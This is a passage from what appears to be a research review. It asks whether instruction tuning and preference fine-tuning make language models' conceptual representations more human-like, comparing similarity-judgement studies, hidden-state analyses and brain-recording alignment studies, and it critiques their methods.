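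Studdiford and colleagues also found that tuned models' maps placed objects of the same category closer together, and objects of different categories further apart, than base models' maps did. This resembles what corrective feedback did to the small network that Thériault and colleagues trained. But a model that only became more consistent would show a similar change, because random answers blur the difference between a category's members and other objects.

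### Scores after each stage of training

Developers have published copies of four of the models, from three families, at several stages of training, and Studdiford and colleagues scored each copy separately. The last row of the table below is a recalculation, because the published averages include Instella 3B, a small open model from AMD, at every stage except RLVR, where it has no score.

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
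|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instella 3B | 0.241 | 0.293 | 0.374 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.358 | 0.301 | 0.352 | 0.424 |
| OLMo 13B | 0.299 | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.179 | 0.347 | 0.357 | 0.241 |
| Published average | 0.269 | 0.333 | 0.372 | 0.360 |
| Average of the three models with all four stages | 0.279 | 0.347 | 0.372 | 0.360 |

Without Instella, the first two averages are slightly higher, but the average still rises at SFT, rises less at DPO and dips slightly at RLVR. However, Llama 3.1 8B's score falls from 0.358 to 0.301 at SFT, and OLMo 7B's falls from 0.357 to 0.241 at RLVR.

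The Llama fall is probably a labelling error. In the complete ranking, the score of 0.358 belongs to Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B, and 0.424 belongs to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. According to its model card, *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B* is Ai2's finished model, after SFT, DPO and RLVR. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is Meta's own assistant, trained with a different recipe. The Llama 3.1 8B base model doesn't appear in the ranking. If the ranking is right, the Tülu scores are 0.301 after SFT, 0.352 after DPO and 0.358 after RLVR, and without a base score there is no evidence of a fall at SFT.

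That leaves only the two OLMo models with scores at all four stages. Their scores average about 0.24 for the base models, 0.37 after SFT, 0.38 after DPO and 0.33 after RLVR. SFT accounts for most of the rise in both, but Instella gained more from DPO (0.081) than from SFT (0.052). The drop after RLVR comes entirely from OLMo 7B, which fell by 0.116, while OLMo 13B and the corrected Tülu series each rose by less than 0.01. RLVR uses no human judgment of the answers, so there was little reason to expect it to raise the scores. But a drop in one model out of three is too little evidence that RLVR makes concepts less human-like, particularly with only one score per checkpoint.

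A later stage of pretraining raised Instella's score from 0.106 to 0.241, a larger gain than SFT or DPO produced. A model can therefore improve substantially on this measure before any feedback fine-tuning.

### Better answers or better concepts

The main objection to the study of answers is that the score also depends on how well a model answers questions in a set format, a skill that SFT trains directly. If a base model continues the text with another question or picks a candidate at random, the map built from its answers will look unlike a human's, regardless of what its hidden states contain.

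The procedure may have widened the gap. Every model received a system prompt describing it as a helpful assistant, which base models aren't trained to use. Adding "Answer:" to the base models' prompt was a reasonable way to help them, but it also made the two conditions different. Each model also ran with its default sampling settings, which control how random its answers are and can differ between two versions of the same model.

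Low scores are also closer to chance than they look, because Procrustes analysis picks the best-fitting rotation, which gives even unrelated maps a score above zero. For two random clouds of 128 points spread evenly over 30 dimensions, the expected R² is about 0.17 (roughly 0.72 × 30/128). The expected score is lower when a few dimensions dominate, as they probably do in the human map, and one old base model scored only 0.025. Still, the base scores of 0.143 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.104 for Qwen 2.5 7B may contain almost no information about those models' concepts. If so, a large gain after tuning doesn't show that the concepts changed.

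Ai2 published ordinary benchmark scores for the same three stages of the Tülu series, which allows a small check. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its answer, PopQA tests factual knowledge, and BigBenchHard tests reasoning on difficult tasks.

| Tülu 3 8B | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the human map (R²) | 0.301 | 0.352 | 0.358 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
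| PopQA | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
| BigBenchHard | 67.9 | 65.8 | 66.0 |

Human-likeness rises along with instruction-following, clearly at DPO and barely at RLVR, while factual knowledge stays flat and reasoning slips a little. This fits the objection, though three data points are weak evidence. But instruction-following as IFEval measures it can't be the whole explanation, because Meta's own assistant scores 80.6 on IFEval, slightly below the finished Tülu model, and 0.424 on the human map, well above Tülu's 0.358.

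Across the wider set of models, human-likeness correlated at 0.68 with IFEval and at 0.74 with BigBenchHard, and the two benchmarks correlated at 0.44 with each other. If all three figures cover the same models, IFEval alone accounts for 46% of the variance in human-likeness, BigBenchHard alone for 55%, and the two together for about 70%, so instruction-following adds roughly 15 percentage points to what BigBenchHard explains. Studdiford and colleagues infer from these correlations that their score partly reflects both abilities, which seems right. The coefficient of 0.13 therefore mixes the two, because the regression includes no measure of instruction-following. They also note that base models often have less human-like maps than their BigBenchHard scores would suggest. The easiest explanation is that those models have knowledge that doesn't show up in their answers to the triplet questions.

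*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence, without any fine-tuning, that base models contain information their answers in such tests don't show. The study gave the base model Llama 3 70B some solved examples followed by a description of an object, and had it supply the word. It also recorded the hidden state from which the model would produce its answer. Going from 1 example to 24 raised the share of correct words from 79.5% to 89.5%. The hidden states also became better at predicting people's odd-one-out choices in THINGS, levelling off at 52.4% after 48 examples. Guessing gives 33.3%, and disagreement between people limits any predictor to about 67.7%.

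The model's weights did not change in that experiment, so a model's apparent agreement with people can rise just because the prompt makes the task clear. Instruction tuning may have a similar effect by making the model treat every prompt as a task. For a fairer comparison, researchers could show base models a few solved triplets and then measure the probabilities they assign to the two candidate words, so the models wouldn't have to write a well-formed reply.

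### Hidden states on word triplets

Linhardt and colleagues avoid the problem of badly formed answers by reading similarity from hidden states. They have 14 models in both a base and a tuned version. For some of these, the table gives the share of word triplets on which the model matches the human majority:

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.67 | 0.78 |
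| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Minitron 4B | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| OpenELM 450M | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Individual people agree with the majority 82% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and a method based on people's ratings of how strongly words relate to the senses and to actions reaches 74%.

The average gain over the 14 pairs is 0.056, but nearly all of it comes from the four Qwen models and Minitron, which gain 0.14 on average. The other nine gain 0.01. With 2,539 triplets, the sampling error of a single score is about 0.008, so Llama's rise from 0.81 to 0.82 could easily be noise. OpenELM 450M already matched the average person before tuning. In most of these models, instruction tuning barely changed how human-like this aspect of the representation was.

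Three models have both a base and a tuned score in each study, which makes it possible to set the two kinds of evidence side by side:

| Model | Agreement from hidden states, base → tuned | R² from answers, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.126 → 0.321 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.77 → 0.82 | 0.178 → 0.440 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 → 0.79 | 0.104 → 0.459 |

The columns use different scales and items, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable. But the Gemma base models' hidden states already agreed with people on 77% of word triplets, while the maps built from their answers about objects ranked near the bottom. Most of Gemma's improvement in the study of answers therefore seems to come from better answering. Qwen 2.5 7B, by contrast, gains a lot on both measures.

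### Large coordinates in the Qwen and Minitron models

The Qwen result could still come from how cosine similarity behaves. Suppose a hidden state has one very large coordinate unrelated to meaning and two small ones that distinguish animals from vehicles. Let lion be (10, 1, 0), tiger (−10, 1, 0) and taxi (10, 0, 1). The cosine similarity is −0.98 between lion and tiger and 0.99 between lion and taxi, so lion is rated closer to taxi. If the large coordinate shrinks from 10 to 0.5, the two values become 0.6 and 0.2, and lion is rated closer to tiger. This would look like a large gain in human-likeness, even though the model distinguished animals from vehicles equally well before and after, and a probe would have found the distinction both times.

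Some evidence suggests that the Qwen and Minitron base models have an unusual geometry of this kind. Linhardt and colleagues also measured whether the distances in a model reflect how strongly people agreed. Layers that matched more human choices usually did better on this measure too. The main exceptions were layers of the Qwen and Minitron base models, which did worse on it than their number of matching choices would predict. These two families also gained most from tuning. The researchers didn't test for dominant coordinates directly. They subtracted each layer's average from all its hidden states, which removes an offset that all words share but not a large coordinate that varies from word to word.

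The input also differed between the two versions. Base models received the bare word, while tuned models received it inside their chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message. Linhardt and colleagues put a start-of-text marker before the word only for models that require one, and Qwen 2.5 doesn't. Its base model therefore processes a short word at the first position, where language models often produce abnormally large hidden states. In the chat template, other tokens come before the word, so part of Qwen's gain could come from the template rather than from training.

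One reason to doubt this explanation is that two Qwen models trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored only 0.64 and 0.71 from hidden states, although the larger one scored 0.80 from its answers. If they also received the word inside a template, the template was not enough to raise their scores. But they started from versions of Qwen specialized in mathematics, so they aren't a clean comparison either. Giving the tuned Qwen models bare words, and the base models words inside a template, would be a fairly easy way to settle the question.

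Using each model's best layer is a smaller concern. It inflates scores by selecting lucky results, especially since Linhardt and colleagues also choose among several points within each layer. But it inflates scores for base and tuned models about equally, so it shouldn't create a gap of 0.13. The best layer can also differ between the two versions, so a gain shows that human-like similarities are easier to read somewhere in the tuned model, not that any given layer has become more human-like.

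### Agreement with the majority

A model can match the majority on most triplets and still predict poorly how strongly people agree. Linhardt and colleagues calculate an agreement score for each triplet. If 15 of 20 people choose one word and 5 choose the other, the score is (15 − 5)/20 = 0.5. They compare this score with 1 − *c*, where *c* is the smaller of the two words' distances to the anchor in the model, divided by the larger. If people are evenly split, the two words should be about equally far from the anchor, and both numbers should be near zero. The correlation between the two numbers stayed below 0.4 and didn't depend on model size.

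Scoring against the majority or the average may also make tuned models look better than they are. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models predict the distribution of people's responses, found that base models were generally more accurate on questions where people disagree and tuned models on questions where they agree. Neither similarity study gives a model credit for representing disagreement. A tuned model could score higher by moving toward the most common view of what counts as similar, even if it lost information about other views, and the studies can't show whether this happened.

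### Why FastText does well and GPT-5.4 doesn't lead

The revised version of the study of answers includes FastText and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for comparison. FastText, a much older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on how people use that word in text, scores high. GPT-5.4 does worse than some much smaller models.

A researcher can calculate the similarity of two words directly from their FastText vectors, so the result doesn't depend on following instructions. The choice of objects probably helps FastText too. Of the 128 objects, 31 are foods and 20 are animals, and words within each group appear in similar sentences. A method that learns little more than these broad groups reproduces many of the largest distances in the human map.

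Harder tests reveal FastText's weaknesses. Xu and colleagues found that it predicted 43.5% of individual odd-one-out choices in THINGS, compared with 52.4% for the hidden states of Llama 3 70B. On a scale where guessing is 0% and the human limit is 100%, FastText scores about 30% and Llama about 56%. So a model with fairly crude concepts can still score high on the 128-object map.

GPT-5.4 surely has more knowledge of these objects than any model in the ranking, but after a certain point more knowledge seems to stop helping. The tuned Gemma 3 models score 0.438 with 4 billion parameters, 0.431 with 12 billion and 0.460 with 27 billion. Once a model can answer reliably, its score probably depends more on which kind of similarity it uses. The question doesn't specify one, and the human map comes from people who were looking at photographs. Xu and colleagues found that Llama's largest failures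 came when people had relied on color or texture. A model that compares a pumpkin and a basketball by their uses isn't wrong, but it will disagree with someone who noticed that both are round and orange.

### Abstract words and figurative language

Both main studies rely heavily on concrete things, and how well models agree with people seems to depend partly on how concrete the words are. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) chose 40 German nouns with similar meanings but different degrees of concreteness. Forty people judged all 9,880 possible triplets between them, with one person judging each triplet. The researchers compared the resulting similarities with the word vectors of five models.

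| Model | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.53 |
| FastText | 0.51 |
| BERT large | 0.37 |
| BERT base | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 |

Fixed word vectors again perform best here, but the comparison is unfair to BERT and GPT-2 because Iaia and colleagues used the vectors that enter those models' first layer, before the network has processed the word.

They then removed whatever a linear model could predict from ratings of concreteness and repeated the comparison. Agreement with people fell by 20.6% on average, whereas removing word length, frequency or spelling similarity never lowered it by more than 7.6%. Concreteness clearly matters for these words, though the researchers had chosen them to vary in it. This is a reason not to assume that results for concrete words like "lion" and "banjo" also hold for abstract ones like "justice" and "harassment". The study can't show whether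 tuning helps more with concrete or abstract words, because all five models predate modern instruction tuning. The result for emotion words in the study of answers suggests that tuned models have an advantage on at least one kind of abstract word, though the same doubts about answering apply.

Agreement also falls when a sentence isn't meant literally. Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, had 211 students and several instruction-tuned models rate sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic or concerning. They compared the ratings directly and used RSA to compare how the ratings arranged the sentences relative to one another. Models agreed with people more on the ratings than on the arrangement. On both measures, they agreed more for conventional and emotional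 sentences than for most figurative ones, and idioms and Gen Z slang showed the clearest differences in arrangement. For sarcastic sentences, the arrangement from Llama 3.2 3B correlated with the human one at 0.007. Within the Gemma family, a larger model was not noticeably closer to people.

The size of the remaining gap is uncertain. To estimate the highest score a model could reach, Bollepally and colleagues compared two halves of the human participants, and they report correlations of 0.95 to 1.00 in one place and 0.75 to 0.85 in another. Measured against the lower range, GPT-4 is close to the human limit for some kinds of sentence. The researchers tested no base models, so their results can't be used to estimate the effect of tuning. They did find that such arrangements are sensitive to the prompt. When they told the models to stay within the ten-point scale and justify each rating in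 one sentence, agreement with people generally rose on both measures, including the one meant to capture the models' underlying representations, even though the models had not changed.

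## Comparisons with human brain recordings

To compare a model with brain recordings, researchers have a person read or hear a text in a scanner, give the model the same text, and test how well the model's internal values predict the person's brain activity. Because the model isn't asked anything, this method avoids a problem with similarity tasks, where a model's score can depend on how well it handles the question.

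Two studies that used this approach on base and instruction-tuned models reached different conclusions. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw, Montariol and colleagues, 2023) found that instruction tuning raised agreement with brain activity by 6.2% on average. *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing in the human brain* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models agreed better with brain activity but that instruction tuning made no difference. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the three tuned models that appear in both studies gained only about 2% in the 2023 study.

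### How a brain comparison works

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It measures them in thousands of small cubes of brain called voxels. In one of the three datasets that Aw and colleagues used, eight people read a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Each word appeared for half a second, and the scanner took an image every two seconds.

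The researchers first shrink the model's hidden state for each word to ten numbers, using a method that keeps the directions in which the hidden states vary most. They then average these numbers over the words in each two-second window. Blood flow peaks about six seconds after a word appears, so the prediction for each image uses the four preceding windows, or 40 numbers. For each voxel, a ridge regression finds the weights *w* that minimize

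‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + α‖*w*‖²,

where *y* is the voxel's recorded activity, *X* contains the 40 numbers for each image, and the second term discourages large weights. The regression learns from three of the four scanning runs and predicts the fourth. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, and each model gets the score of its best layer.

Even a perfect model can't reach a correlation of 1, because head movements and the scanner add noise. Researchers estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation the recordings allow, from how consistent people's responses are when they read or hear the same text again. Dividing a model's correlation by this ceiling gives a normalized score. The ceiling is only 0.104 for the *Harry Potter* data, 0.210 for a dataset of five people listening to stories, and 0.359 for one in which people read short passages one sentence at a time.

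These ceilings are rough. LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, scores 0.118 on *Harry Potter* and 0.405 on the short passages, both above the estimated ceiling. Noise in the recordings can cause this. If half the variance in each recording is signal and half is noise, two recordings correlate at 0.5, but a noise-free prediction of the signal correlates with either one at √0.5, or about 0.71. A normalized score above 1 therefore suggests that the ceiling estimate is too low.

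This method gives only indirect evidence about category boundaries. The researchers fit a new regression for each model, and like a refitted probe, it can miss that a message has crossed the old boundary. Ten numbers per word are also unlikely to capture a distinction as fine as rude versus harassing. In addition, the people in the scanner were following a story rather than sorting anything into categories.

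### Where the 6% comes from

Aw and colleagues compared 17 tuned models with the eight base models they came from. Five of the base models belong to Google's older T5 family and three to LLaMA. The table gives scores averaged over the three datasets, before normalization. The average noise ceiling is 0.224.

| Base model | Base score | Tuned scores | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 0.135 | 0.153 | +13% |
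| T5-base | 0.162 | 0.161 to 0.163 | 0% |
| T5-large | 0.141 | 0.165 to 0.177 | +21% |
| T5-XL | 0.183 | 0.193 to 0.201 | +8% |
| T5-XXL | 0.246 | 0.239 to 0.240 | −3% |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.226 | 0.223 to 0.235 | +1% |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.220 | 0.225 to 0.229 | +3% |
| LLaMA 33B | 0.227 | 0.232 | +2% |

The tuned model scored higher in 13 of the 17 comparisons, but the gains were concentrated in the weaker base models. The ten models tuned from the four smaller T5 models gained 9.6% on average, and the other seven gained 0.9%. T5-large contributed the most, partly because its base version scored unusually low on the five-listener dataset (0.082, against 0.188 for the smaller T5-base).

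The average also leaves out four GPT-2 models, which all scored slightly lower after instruction tuning. Aw and colleagues excluded them because the models performed close to random on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the tuning had probably not taught them much. That is a fair reason, but including them would lower the average gain from about 6% to about 4.4%.

Aw and colleagues also ran a small check on newer models with two other measures, and described the trends as similar:

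| Model | Regression, base → tuned | CKA, base → tuned | RSA, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.76 → 0.72 | 1.94 → 2.44 | 0.63 → 0.70 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.90 → 0.94 | 2.25 → 2.55 | 0.62 → 0.72 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.97 → 1.02 | 1.81 → 2.00 | 0.65 → 0.63 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 1.08 → 1.08 | 2.51 → 2.77 | 0.68 → 0.65 |

The regression scores in this table are normalized, and the CKA scores must also be rescaled, since some exceed 1, the maximum for ordinary CKA. CKA rises in all four models, but the regression score rises in only two, and RSA rises for Gemma and falls for LLaMA-2. These mixed results are weaker support than the phrase "similar trends" suggests.

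### The LLaMA-7B training run

The best evidence that tuning itself causes the gain is an experiment in which Aw and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B themselves. They trained it for three passes through the Alpaca dataset, which contains 52,000 instructions with model-written responses. The model's agreement with brain recordings, measured at regular intervals, rose as training went on.

Aw and colleagues then repeated the training with the instructions removed. In one example, they cut "Write a short paragraph about the given topic" and kept only the topic and the paragraph. Agreement with the brain recordings also rose in this run, but by less than when the instructions were included. They conclude that part of the original gain comes from the additional text and part from learning to follow instructions.

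The first half of that conclusion seems solid, and it means that some of the gain has nothing to do with instructions. The second half is less certain, because removing the instruction also shortens the text and leaves many responses with no visible reason for their form. A control that paired each response with the wrong instruction would keep the amount of text the same.

The gain may also reflect a general improvement in language ability or knowledge. Across models, brain agreement correlated at 0.81 with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, but it correlated at 0.95 with the logarithm of model size, and larger models generally score higher on MMLU. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), training a model to reduce its brain agreement made it worse at language tasks, which also links brain agreement to general competence.

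Tuning that raised a model's brain score did not always bring it closer to human reading times. Aw and colleagues tested whether 179 people read more slowly on the words that a model predicted poorly. Tuning left this agreement unchanged or reduced it in half the models. For T5-large, training on Google's FLAN instruction data raised the brain score by 17% but cut the correlation with reading times from 0.303 to 0.145.

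### Attention weights and backward glances

Gao and colleagues used recordings from 50 people who read five short science articles in a scanner while a camera tracked their eyes. From the models, they used attention weights rather than hidden states. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier word when it updates a word's hidden state. Each layer has several attention heads with separate weights, from 12 heads in the smallest GPT-2 to 64 in LLaMA 65B.

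For each of 7,388 word pairs in 148 sentences, the researchers counted how often each reader's eyes jumped back from the later word to the earlier one, and added up each voxel's activity at those moments. They then predicted these values from the attention weights for the same pairs, fitting the fMRI regressions on 133 sentences and testing them on the other 15.

Agreement with both human eye movements and human brain activity rose with model size. Alpaca and Vicuna, two tuned versions of LLaMA, did no better than LLaMA at either 7 or 13 billion parameters, and no brain region showed a significant difference. The study also included tuned Gemma and Mistral models, but compared them with LLaMA 7B instead of their own base versions, so those comparisons can't isolate the effect of tuning.

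A second dataset, from people listening to a Chinese audiobook, gave the same result for Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. When those listeners answered multiple-choice questions about the story, the 8-billion-parameter base model predicted their brain activity slightly better than the tuned model (0.219 against 0.211). At 70 billion parameters, the tuned model was slightly better (0.259 against 0.243).

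The peer-review file for *Increasing large language models' alignment with language processing in the human brain* contains the four referees' reports and the replies of the corresponding author, Li. One referee, the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, objected that in the first version of the study, Li's team had tested the main regressions on the same data used to fit them. That favors larger models, which have more attention heads and therefore more predictors. It mattered less for the result on tuning, because a base model and its tuned version have the same number of heads. Li's team reprocessed the recordings and tested on held-out sentences, and the findings on model size and tuning both held. The original title included the claim that instruction tuning doesn't increase agreement with the brain, but the published title doesn't mention tuning.

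Nastase also asked why the study didn't compare hidden states, as he had expected from the title. Li replied that people don't read in order. The first participant's eyes moved through one sentence as "humans humans Could humans on Mars on some some day", and a model given that sequence would produce meaningless hidden states. This is a good reason not to compare hidden states for the reading data, but it doesn't apply to the audiobook, where everyone heard the words in the same order. Li's team used attention weights there too, to make the two analyses comparable, so they didn't run the most direct test of the earlier finding.

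### Why the results differ

| | Aw and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Internal values | hidden states | attention weights |
| Text | stories and short passages | science articles, plus a Chinese audiobook |
| Part of the brain | language network | whole brain |
| Tuned models compared with their own base | 17 | 4, plus 2 for the audiobook |
| Effect of tuning | +6.2% on average | none detected |

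The choice of internal values probably matters most. Gao and colleagues compared the attention weights directly and found little difference between LLaMA and its tuned versions, except in the upper layers of Vicuna 13B. Nearly identical attention weights must predict brain activity about equally well, so the null result is unsurprising. Hidden states can change even when attention weights don't, because each layer also transforms every word's hidden state separately.

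The tuned models' attention weights shifted when a request such as "Please paraphrase this sentence:" came before the text, but LLaMA's did not shift in this way. The people in the scanner received no such request, so a comparison based on ordinary reading may leave out the situation in which tuning changes attention most.

The study may also have been unable to detect an effect as small as 2%. LLaMA 30B is more than twice the size of LLaMA 13B, yet the difference in how well they matched the brain recordings only bordered on significance (*p* = 0.051), in one small region.

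Aw and colleagues suggest that their larger models gained little from tuning because they were already near the noise ceiling. Their table fits that explanation, except that scores on the short passages kept rising past the ceiling. LLaMA 33B reached 0.426 on those passages, and its tuned version reached 0.436. A more likely explanation is that large base models already have most of what tuning adds. The ceiling also can't explain the null result of Gao and colleagues, because agreement in their data was still rising at 65 billion parameters.

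The two studies also disagree about the effect of model size within the LLaMA family. Aw and colleagues report nearly the same average score for LLaMA 7B (0.226) and LLaMA 33B (0.227), whereas Gao and colleagues find a clear rise from 7 to 65 billion parameters. This is another sign that hidden states and attention weights capture different aspects of agreement with the brain.

### Further tests with hidden states

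*Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (Lei, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared models' hidden states with brain recordings of Mandarin speakers listening to *The Little Prince*. On average, five instruction-tuned models predicted brain activity better than their base versions. The paper describes this difference as statistically significant in its introduction but only as a trend in its results section. The tuned models were also better at matching sentences to their translations (*p* = 0.03125). That value is 1/32, the lowest a one-sided permutation test can give for five pairs, and it requires every tuned model to do better than its base version. If the brain comparison used the same test, at least one tuned model must have predicted brain activity worse than its base version.

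*Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that tuning improved agreement with brain recordings in models that process both images and text. On balance, the hidden-state studies suggest that tuning slightly increases this agreement.

An overall score may hide larger changes in how well a model predicts activity in particular brain regions. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) specialized models in six areas, including social and numerical thinking, either by fine-tuning them or just by adding a prompt. For each area, they ranked the six specialists by how well they predicted activity in the associated brain regions.

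The matching specialist ranked above chance on average in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and significantly so in 12. Training on pirate English or prompting the model to be an expert on vintage typewriters had no comparable effect. Overall prediction accuracy hardly changed, so a stable average doesn't prove that a model's representation stayed the same. Gao and colleagues probably didn't miss an effect of tuning for this reason, because they also looked for differences in individual regions. A prompt alone can shift the match, so better agreement with brain recordings, like better agreement with similarity judgments, needn't come from a change in the model's concepts.

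### The missing test of RLHF

Most of the tuned models in the two main studies had only supervised fine-tuning, often on answers that other models had written. Aw and colleagues' main set of models includes one trained with RLHF, StableVicuna 13B. It scored slightly lower than Vicuna 13B on all three datasets, with an overall score of 0.225 compared with 0.229.

A difference of 0.004 in one model is almost no evidence about RLHF in general. The comparison is also inexact, because StableVicuna came out before the version of Vicuna in the study and must have started from an earlier one. Meta used preference data to train the Llama 3 assistants that Gao and colleagues tested, but comparing them with the base models can't separate the effect of that stage from the effects of the others. A proper test would measure an open model's agreement with brain recordings before and after its preference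 stage, using a model such as OLMo or Tülu.

### Social and emotional meaning

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (June 2026), Hong, Shao and Feng examined which kinds of meaning models share with people. They used magnetoencephalography to record one person telling eight stories and 22 people listening to them. This method measures the magnetic fields of neural activity and follows that activity much faster than fMRI can. Twenty other people and five language models rated 766 words from the stories on ten dimensions, such as space, emotion and causality. The researchers then tested how well each set of ratings explained the match between the speaker's brain activity and the listeners', beyond what the sound of the speech could explain.

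Human and model ratings both helped, and larger models' ratings were closer to people's. Models differed most from people in their ratings of animacy, emotion and socialness. Those differences could matter for a concept like harassment, which depends on how one person treats another and how that feels.

Hong and colleagues can't show whether fine-tuning narrows or widens these gaps. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 without base versions for comparison, and they used the models' ratings rather than their hidden states. A much more direct test would be to predict the same recordings from an open model's hidden states before and after fine-tuning, one dimension at a time.

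## Typical cases, borderline cases and human disagreement

Human categories are graded. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, though both are birds. Near the edge of a category, people disagree about what belongs in it. For example, they may disagree about whether an insurance policy that covers "car accessories" covers a GPS navigation system damaged in an accident. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses 138 such insurance cases, which earlier researchers had put to 1,338 native English speakers in the United States. Even everyday words can mean different things to different people. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that a common noun has 10 to 30 conceptual variants. One person's answers can also change over time, so someone who calls the GPS an accessory today may not do so next month.

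Most of the similarity and brain studies compare models with a human average or majority, which hides differences between people. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that agreement at the group level can overstate how closely models resemble people.

Suppose 60 of 100 people say the message about being ignored is harassment. A model that always calls it harassment matches the majority but doesn't reflect the disagreement. A model that calls it harassment 60% of the time matches the split, but that split could arise in different ways. Perhaps 60 people always call it harassment and 40 never do, because they draw the boundary in different places. Or perhaps all 100 are unsure and each calls it harassment 60% of the time, so they share one blurred boundary.

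### Good categories, weak typicality

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models represent typicality. It compared the vectors of more than 40 models with people's judgments of 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from classic 1970s experiments.

The models did fairly well on the categories themselves. When the researchers clustered each model's vectors, agreement with the human categories reached about 0.55 at the best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact level is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The main text gives an average of about 0.45 for the vectors that enter the first layer, but the detailed table for those vectors has no value above 0.29.

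For typicality, they correlated people's ratings with the cosine similarity between each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird". The columns give the three sets of human data.

| Vectors | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT large, input | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B, input | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
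| Gemma 2 9B, best layer for categories | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B, input | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 70B, best layer for categories | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Shani and colleagues conclude that language models do not capture the internal structure of human categories. This conclusion seems too strong, because a few large coordinates can distort cosine similarity, and a probe trained on typicality ratings might recover information that cosine similarity does not reflect. The table does show that a layer can separate birds from furniture without placing robins closer to "bird" than penguins are.

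They also argue that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. For *N* items sorted into groups of sizes *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on, they add up two costs:

*L* = [log₂ *N* − (1/*N*) Σ *n*ᵢ log₂ *n*ᵢ] + β · (average squared distance of items from the center of their group).

The bracket is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is, and β, which they set to 1, is the weight on the spread within groups. Take four messages at −2, −1, 1 and 2 on a line. Splitting them in the middle gives a bracket of 1 bit and a spread of 0.25, for a total of 1.25. If people consider the message at −1 harassment and group it with the two on the right, the bracket falls to 0.81 but the spread rises to 1.17, for a total of 1.98.

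The models' clusters always scored better than the human categories, but this is weak evidence that people and models compress concepts differently. The researchers made the clusters with k-means, an algorithm that picks groups to minimize the spread within them, which is one term of the score. Human categories weren't chosen to fit a model's geometry, so they were bound to do worse on that term.

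Shani and colleagues followed one model, OLMo 7B, through pretraining, but they didn't compare base models with their tuned versions. OLMo's agreement with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 within the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps. Broad categories seem to form long before feedback fine-tuning, so fine-tuning seems more likely to affect typicality and borderline cases.

### The same concepts in different tasks

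If a model has a stable concept of a tortoise, different tests of that concept should give roughly the same result. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues tested this in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), using 15 reptiles and amphibians and 15 tools. They built three maps of the 30 items from human data: one from features that Belgian students had listed in Dutch, one from triplet choices by Americans, and one from Americans' similarity ratings on a seven-point scale. Despite the differences in task, language and country, each human map accounted for 72% to 96% of the variance in another.

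GPT-3's maps agreed much less with one another. Its map from ratings accounted for less than half the variance in either of the other two. For the feature task, GPT-3's map accounted for 89% of the variance in the human map. The corresponding figures were 80% for triplets and 51% for ratings.

Suresh and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 has no common conceptual core behind its answers. But GPT-3 may have just been bad at using a rating scale. Linhardt and colleagues later found small models with human-like hidden states and near-random answers, so incoherent answers don't necessarily mean that a model's concepts are incoherent. Suresh and colleagues also tested models that are now several generations old, and they did not compare base and tuned versions of the same model. Repeating their study on an open model before and after SFT would show whether the gains on triplet questions carry over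 to other tasks.

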